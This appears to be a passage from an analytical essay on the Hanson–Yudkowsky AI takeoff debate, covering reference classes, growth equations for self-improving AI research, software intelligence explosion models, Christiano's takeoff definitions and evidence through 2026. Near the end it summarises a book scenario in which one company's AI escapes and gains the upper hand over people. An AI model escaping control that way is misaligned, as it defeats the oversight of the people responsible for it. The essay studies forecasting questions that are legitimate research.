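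Hanson protested in the comments that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, including long after the June 2008 post. He didn't see how anyone could accuse him of trying to end the conversation. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't do this, but insisted that he had in this post. Another commenter defended Hanson, arguing that predicting an argument will be weak is different from refusing to hear it. The weeks of debate in 2008 support Hanson on this point.

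Hanson also described inside and outside views as a continuum. People taking a more outside view use abstractions based on surface features of widely known value, while those taking a more inside view use more internal features and longer chains of inference. He cared about how well grounded the abstractions were, and had earlier demanded vetted ones. He invited Yudkowsky to say what details the words "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, why omitting them is harmless in this case, and how other people who relied on those words had fared. Yudkowsky preferred to remove the labels and list the bare events, and he thought that one could then learn very little about self-improving AI from farming.

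### Choosing the class

Philosophers of probability call the underlying difficulty the *reference class problem*. A 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons belongs to both the class of smokers and the class of marathon runners, and the share of people who live to 80 differs between the two. If an insurer narrows the class until it matches her in every respect, she is the only member left. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the problem affects all the main accounts of probability, not only the one that equates it with frequency. Insurers manage because they have enough deaths on record to test which features matter, but forecasters of AI takeoff have no comparable record.

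Yudkowsky came closest to a rule when he suggested that the past cases should differ from the new one no more than they differ from one another, and that similar forces should be at work in each. Homework easily meets both conditions. Hanson's series meets the first better than one might expect, because animal brains and modern industry are so different that AI may differ no more from either than they do from each other. But such a varied class can support only a loose forecast. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky complained that nobody should be able to say that the next growth mode will have a doubling time between a month and a year. He admitted that this argument was suspect, since it amounts to saying that if he doesn't know, nobody else can.

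Hanson's own choices show how much freedom forecasters still have in picking a reference class. In the 2010 comments, he took previous examples of contact as the obvious outside view of meeting aliens. Yudkowsky asked why one should not plot how contact becomes more peaceful as technology advances, and predict extremely peaceful aliens. He thought Hanson used much the same reasoning to expect that AIs would trade with people. The research group AI Impacts recorded Hanson's view that, from the outside, the AI boom then under way did not look different from earlier ones. That boom has since gone much further, so the earlier booms were a poor guide. They also supported the opposite forecast from his growth series, which made a great transition look overdue.

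In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), a critic on LessWrong argued that people need causal reasoning even to know when a trend is relevant. He was responding to Hanson's more recent forecast of a transition lasting about a decade. He asked readers to imagine that the United States accidentally drops a 100-megaton nuclear bomb on New York, and to consider whether this could cause human extinction. The explosion would change the economy in minutes, far faster than any transition in Hanson's series, yet nobody would treat that mismatch as evidence about the bomb's effects. People know the growth series is irrelevant because they have already thought about what a bomb does.

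The example works because physicists understand bombs well. It shows that causal knowledge can rule out a reference class, but it doesn't support any particular causal account of AI. Hanson made a similar point in the comments, writing that the critic called his use of historical rates arbitrary but offered no other basis for estimating them and appealed only to uncertainty.

*Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) proposed combining several reference classes and models instead of looking for a single right class. The post distinguished this from Bayesian model averaging, which assumes that one of the models is correct but allows for doubt about which one. Combining models makes sense when forecasters can learn from past results how much weight to give each one. With AI takeoff they have to choose the weights by judgment, so someone who trusts taw and someone who trusts Hanson will still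 make very different forecasts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, suggested in 2021 that people stop using the phrase "outside view" and instead name the method they were using. He had heard the phrase used for extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and distrusting claims that sound weird. He had also heard the same model of AI timelines called both an inside view and an outside view. He estimated that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, yet all of them gained credibility from studies of reference classes.

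Yudkowsky replied that people would just start calling everything "reference class forecasting". He proposed calling a comparison an analogy when the new case differs from the members of a class more than those members differ from one another. He would therefore still have called Hanson's growth forecast an analogy, thirteen years after Hanson rejected that description, although Hanson had meant something different by the word.

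### Yudkowsky's own record

One clear advantage of arguing about internal causes is that people can at least test each other's claims. Yudkowsky (2008) makes this point in *The Outside View's Domain*, through a dialogue between Plato and an invented critic. Plato infers from sleeping and waking that the dead return to life. The critic asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns out and stays out, and says that two people with rival comparisons have no way to settle the matter. Yudkowsky gives Plato a good reply at the end, which is that people who argue about causes may only be "coming to agreement on folly", and that either of the crude comparisons may be more reliable.

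The weak inside view does little to prevent this. It bans numbers but still allows very bold predictions. In 2010 Yudkowsky's example of a "weak, vague" prediction was that some AI would eventually go foom locally, rather than as part of a general speedup. The method also requires lopsided support, but forecasters must judge for themselves what counts as lopsided. It also had no track record to support it. In 2008 Yudkowsky could not think of a historical case in which such reasoning had conflicted with extrapolating a trend, and wondered whether he just did not know enough history.

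*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022) collects some of the worst predictions from Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the 2008 debate he imagined a few programmers in a basement using some deep insights to write an AI that could reprogram itself, leading to an intelligence explosion. Garfinkel thought later progress, which took huge amounts of computing and data, fitted Hanson's side better. He added that Hanson had praised Cyc, an attempt to build AI from hand-written knowledge that now looks like a dead end.

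Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked these examples and that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. By the standard Yudkowsky set in 2005, they are a reference class chosen after the question. In one respect, though, they are closer to the homework studies than anything else in the dispute, because one person made all the forecasts, and on similar subjects. The examples show that Yudkowsky could be badly overconfident about technology, but not how often he was.

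The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that for people who open up a new field, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that more cautious experts have cleaner records largely because they made no big claims. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still give his ideas a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without giving unusually reliable probabilities. Another commenter added that funders deciding whether to move nearly all their biosecurity money into AI need the probabilities. Ngo thought few real decisions were so simple or depended so much on the exact probability.

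Ngo's defence explains why Yudkowsky's ideas were worth considering, but it does little to settle Yudkowsky's disagreement with Hanson. Both men already took machine intelligence seriously in 2008. They disagreed about how likely a sudden local takeoff was, and on that question it matters a great deal how reliable a forecaster's probabilities are.

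## The same dispute in later takeoff debates

In December 2008 Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether Moore's law would have kept the same pace by the calendar if the computers of 1970 could already run a human-equivalent researcher in real time. In comments that the two later reprinted, Yudkowsky asked which vetted abstractions Hanson would use to answer. Researchers have since tried to answer the Moore's law question with data.

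### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky gave his own answer in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). By Moore's law, chip speed *s* grows exponentially with time, or *s* = *e*ᵗ in suitable units. As long as people do the research, calendar time and the researchers' own time pass together, so the historical data cannot show which of them matters. Yudkowsky assumed that it was the researchers' time, *y*. If the researchers run on the chips they design, their time passes at the speed of the chips:

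d*y*/d*t* = *e*ʸ, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

This goes to infinity at a finite date *C*, like the 36-month sum Yudkowsky used against Kurzweil, but here he also allowed for bottlenecks. If chips would have stagnated for ten years with human engineers, the faster engineers would also be stuck for ten years of their own time, which would be much less calendar time.

Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic. He wanted to show that engineers who run on computers differ from engineers who use them. He guessed that giving Intel's staff chips from ten years earlier or later would change the 18-month doubling time by only a month or so. A former Intel employee disagreed in the comments. He thought progress was probably close to proportional to computing power, and that chips from ten years in the future could make design cycles hundreds of times faster. But he added that shrinking transistors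 also took physical experiments, many of which would not go faster. Yudkowsky replied that he'd had no idea Intel depended so heavily on simulations.

The engineer's account fits the earlier reader's point that chips were becoming harder to design. A simple example, which neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky used, shows how much it matters how fast research gets harder. In it, the first doubling of chip speed takes 18 months, and researchers think twice as fast after each doubling. Each further doubling needs *k* times as much research as the last, so it takes *k*/2 times as long.

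| *k* | Months for the first four doublings | Time for ten doublings | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | 3 years | All doublings fit within 36 months |
| 1.5 | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | 5.7 years | All doublings fit within 72 months |
| 2 | 18, 18, 18, 18 | 15 years | Steady pace |
| 3 | 18, 27, 40.5, 60.8 | 170 years | Ever slower |

Yudkowsky's equation is the case *k* = 1. He argued that an AI improving itself would either stall or go foom, because a moderate pace would need exactly the right degree of diminishing returns. He called that narrow target the "soft-takeoff keyhole". In the illustration the keyhole is at *k* = 2, but it is wider than he suggested. Ten doublings take about ten years at *k* = 1.8 and 24 years at *k* = 2.2. At *k* = 1.8 growth still explodes after 15 years, but people would have a long time to notice.

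Hanson answered with an imaginary company that studies many models of demand for its product. In nearly all of them, demand grows either much more slowly or much faster than the interest rate, so the company tells investors that even a small chance of the fast case justifies investing. Hanson pointed out that very few million-dollar investments return billions. He wrote that finding models with explosive growth is weak evidence that such growth will happen.

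He also argued that we should expect diminishing returns because people make the easiest discoveries first. Many feedback loops in ordinary economies do not produce runaway growth. Better transport, for example, allows more specialisation, which improves transport. Yudkowsky blamed much of the diminishing return in human economies on bad incentives, regulation and the difficulty of organising large groups, none of which need affect a single mind. That may be true, but a single mind would still run out of easy discoveries.

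Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to count researchers. Hanson said that the simplest economic models use one aggregate quantity of labor, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. Yudkowsky asked whether nine women could therefore have a baby in one month. He argued that a hundred times as many people achieve far less than the original number working for a hundred times as long. Since anyone with chips a hundred times faster could choose between more researchers and faster ones, he concluded that the benefit must be at least as great as speeding up time a hundredfold. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately. Yudkowsky's minimum holds only if everything the researchers need speeds up with them, and in his post he had assumed that they had equally fast robots and sensors.

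### Measuring the returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took up the question in "Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?" (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AIs improve AI algorithms and data so quickly that progress accelerates even without more chips. Its likely size is the subject of a second Forethought paper, by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), which derives its model from *semi-endogenous* growth theory. In this branch of growth economics, progress comes from research, but each further advance is harder to find. A simple version is

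growth rate of *S* = *c* × *L*^λ × *S*^(−β)

where *S* is the efficiency of the software, *L* is research labor and *c* is a constant. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, twice the efficiency means twice the labor, so *L* rises in step with *S*. The growth rate then varies with *S*^(λ−β), and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

Both sides of the 2008 argument appear in this equation. Hanson's point about low-hanging fruit corresponds to β, which measures how quickly research gets harder. Yudkowsky's point that nine women can't have a baby in one month corresponds to λ, which falls below 1 when researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. The ratio *r* = λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If λ is 1, then *k* = 2^(1/*r*), and the threshold of *r* = 1 is the same as *k* = 2 in the illustration.

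Davidson and Houlden used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. These correspond to *k* values from 5.7 down to 1.2, with 1.8 in the middle. This range allows for both a rapid stall and a rapid explosion. The outcome also depends on how much the first fully automated research speeds up progress and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

Davidson and Houlden thought it about 60% likely that such an explosion would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. To illustrate a large explosion, they used the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold gain would turn about 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million much more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed.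 But Davidson and Houlden described their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and did not put much faith in the specific numbers.

The main objection is that AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. Testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training a model, and a million extra researchers would have to share the same chips. Economists can express this with the CES formula that Hanson used to join his growth modes. With an exponent of −1, and labor and computing power both at 1, output is 1/2, and unlimited labor raises it only to 1 if computing power stays fixed. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used AI companies' spending to estimate how easily labor can replace computing power. One version of their model implied that it can do so fairly easily, while another, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that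 it hardly can. Better software lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size, which weakens the bottleneck but does not remove it.

This work is a success for Hanson's method. It uses an established kind of growth model, states its assumptions and estimates them from data, much as he asked Yudkowsky to do. The results give some support to Yudkowsky's conclusion, since a sharp acceleration driven by AI research looks like a serious possibility, but much less support to a foom within weeks or hours.

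In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) made locality depend on the type of feedback. They considered a software explosion, in which AIs improve software, a second type in which AIs also improve chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion in which AIs also build the chips and factories. They expected a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and a full-stack explosion to spread it over many countries and industries. The full-stack version resembles Hanson's view that useful advances need contributions from a whole economy. The software version is closer to Yudkowsky's view, although a company with enormous data centers is much larger than his few programmers in a basement.

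### Christiano's trends and Yudkowsky's pattern

In late 2021 Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had worked on safety at OpenAI. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already changes the world a great deal. He defined a slow takeoff as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That is still very fast, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

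Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a jump was that humans had achieved far more than chimpanzees with fairly similar brains. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build a civilisation, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. AI developers, he argued, try to make every system useful and would exploit such potential as they went along. In their published conversation, the two disagreed even about how to describe the slow-takeoff view. Christiano stressed that a slow takeoff means larger effects before the most powerful AI arrives. Yudkowsky found this wording disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect those effects to come later.

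Christiano extrapolated from past trends, but he also had a causal reason to expect continuity, which was that many well-funded competitors were looking for the next improvement. Yudkowsky believed in a deeper pattern, in which a general ability to solve problems can suddenly become effective across many areas. He repeatedly said that AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go champion in 2016, should have surprised someone with Christiano's view. Christiano denied this with growing frustration.

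A related exchange between Yudkowsky and Ngo shows how hard it was to test the deeper regularity. Ngo said that looking more closely at human evolution had moved him away from Yudkowsky's position, because a sharp cultural shift had helped to cause the human breakthrough and would be absent when people trained AIs. Yudkowsky answered that AIs would have other advantages, such as that developers could run more and more of an AI, while human brains cannot merge into a larger brain. He admitted that this argument was specific and that he was unsure how to generalise it. But if each missing cause can be replaced by a new one, the details of the human case provide little support for the general pattern. Yudkowsky had warned Hanson in 2008 about abstractions that history does not tightly constrain, and his own abstraction has the same weakness.

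Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. They disagreed mainly about what would happen near the end, when a bet would be hard to collect, and expected many of the same things before then. They did find one disagreement, about whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level.

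Yudkowsky's forecast was therefore better by a factor of at least two, or one bit. On this evidence alone, an observer who had trusted both men equally should now assign a probability of about two-thirds to Yudkowsky being the more trustworthy forecaster. But the question was about how fast AI would improve at mathematics, and early success there is compatible with either kind of takeoff.

### AI as a normal technology

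In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew on economic history to compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around electricity, almost forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread and affect the economy at a similar pace, even if new methods arrive quickly, because organisations have to change how they work and people are cautious where mistakes are dangerous.

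Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity is better than another round of reference class tennis, because they explain why earlier technologies spread slowly and argue that the same causes still apply. They and Hanson both use economic history but reach very different forecasts. Hanson studied the rare events that changed the growth rate of the whole economy, whereas electricity was one of many inventions within a single growth mode.

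Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025) that people were already adopting AI quickly. They pointed to doctors and lawyers who used chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. That is a fair point, but using a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory. The comparison with electricity is weakest for AI research. An AI company can use its newest model as soon as it works, without having to persuade outside customers, and software improvements need no new factories. Slow diffusion could therefore delay the effects on the wider economy while research inside the company accelerates.

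### The two men's later positions

Hanson restated his view in 2023. He accepted that a sudden local takeoff was logically possible, but he was disappointed that so many people thought it likely when it was so far from prior experience. He wrote that large parts of the world had grown together in earlier transitions, and that one tiny part had not suddenly exterminated the rest. He expected the next transition to take roughly a decade, long enough for people to discover dangerous behaviour through ordinary testing. He also thought the chatbots of the time were especially unlike the self-improving agents that people feared. That last argument is much weaker now, because the leading models work as agents and write most of their developers' code.

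Hanson's historical claim is also less comforting than it sounds. Humans began as a small population in Africa, and the other human species disappeared, which shows that a transition can be very local. He can answer that later transitions were more widely shared, as he argued in 2008.

Yudkowsky's fullest recent statement of his position is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. They argue that anyone who builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods will cause human extinction. In the book's main scenario, one company's AI escapes and gains the upper hand while it still depends on human labor, and only later makes itself far more intelligent. As in Yudkowsky's 2008 position, the takeoff is local and does not require an overnight foom.

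### Evidence up to December 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, is probably the best current measure of the pace of AI. The research group Epoch AI, which produces the index, reported in September 2026 that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. "The Epoch Brief" (Epoch AI, November 2026) noted that this beat the earlier trend. At the earlier rate, a five-point rise would take about four months.

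Yudkowsky expected progress to speed up once computers did the research, and the new score fits that expectation. But it is only one result above a trend, and developers have also been using far more chips, which can raise scores without any self-improvement. A steady rise would not refute him either, because he expected the sharpest change after AIs had taken over the research completely. The index has not yet tested his forecast of a takeoff lasting weeks or hours.

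Direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research would be more useful, but they are scarce. The evaluation organisation METR ran a randomised trial in 2025, "Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity". The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now obsolete, so the trial does not measure the speedup in 2026, but it does give a reason to distrust developers' own estimates. Writing code is also only part of research. If coding takes half the time on a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

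The public evidence on locality favors Hanson so far. Epoch AI reported in "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026) that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied on the index with the model Anthropic had released eight days earlier. The best downloadable models are only some months behind. Hanson argued in 2008 that information leaks and shared standards would keep competitors close together, and both seem to be doing so.

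The tie does not show that the companies would stay close during a takeoff. The leading developers have stronger unreleased models, and how much a lead matters depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every 18 months, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.3 times as capable as its competitor. If it doubles every four weeks, the same lead makes the leader about 90 times as capable. The capability gap could therefore become enormous even if no one fell further behind in time, unless information also began to leak faster.

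Other evidence counts against the specific systems Hanson and Yudkowsky imagined. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their incidental predictions, rated Hanson's slightly better. But Hanson had guessed that brain emulations would arrive before hand-coded AI, and trained neural networks have overtaken both. His estimate of less than 1% concerned a single hand-coded system, so the success of neural networks does not directly test it.

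World output has not yet shown anything like a new growth mode. The International Monetary Fund's October 2025 *World Economic Outlook* forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026, a rate at which output doubles in about 23 years. That is far slower than the monthly doubling in Hanson's forecast or the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view well. But Hanson always expected the change to come with little warning, and Yudkowsky thought an AI could go foom before it had much effect on the economy, so slow growth in 2026 does little to decide between them.
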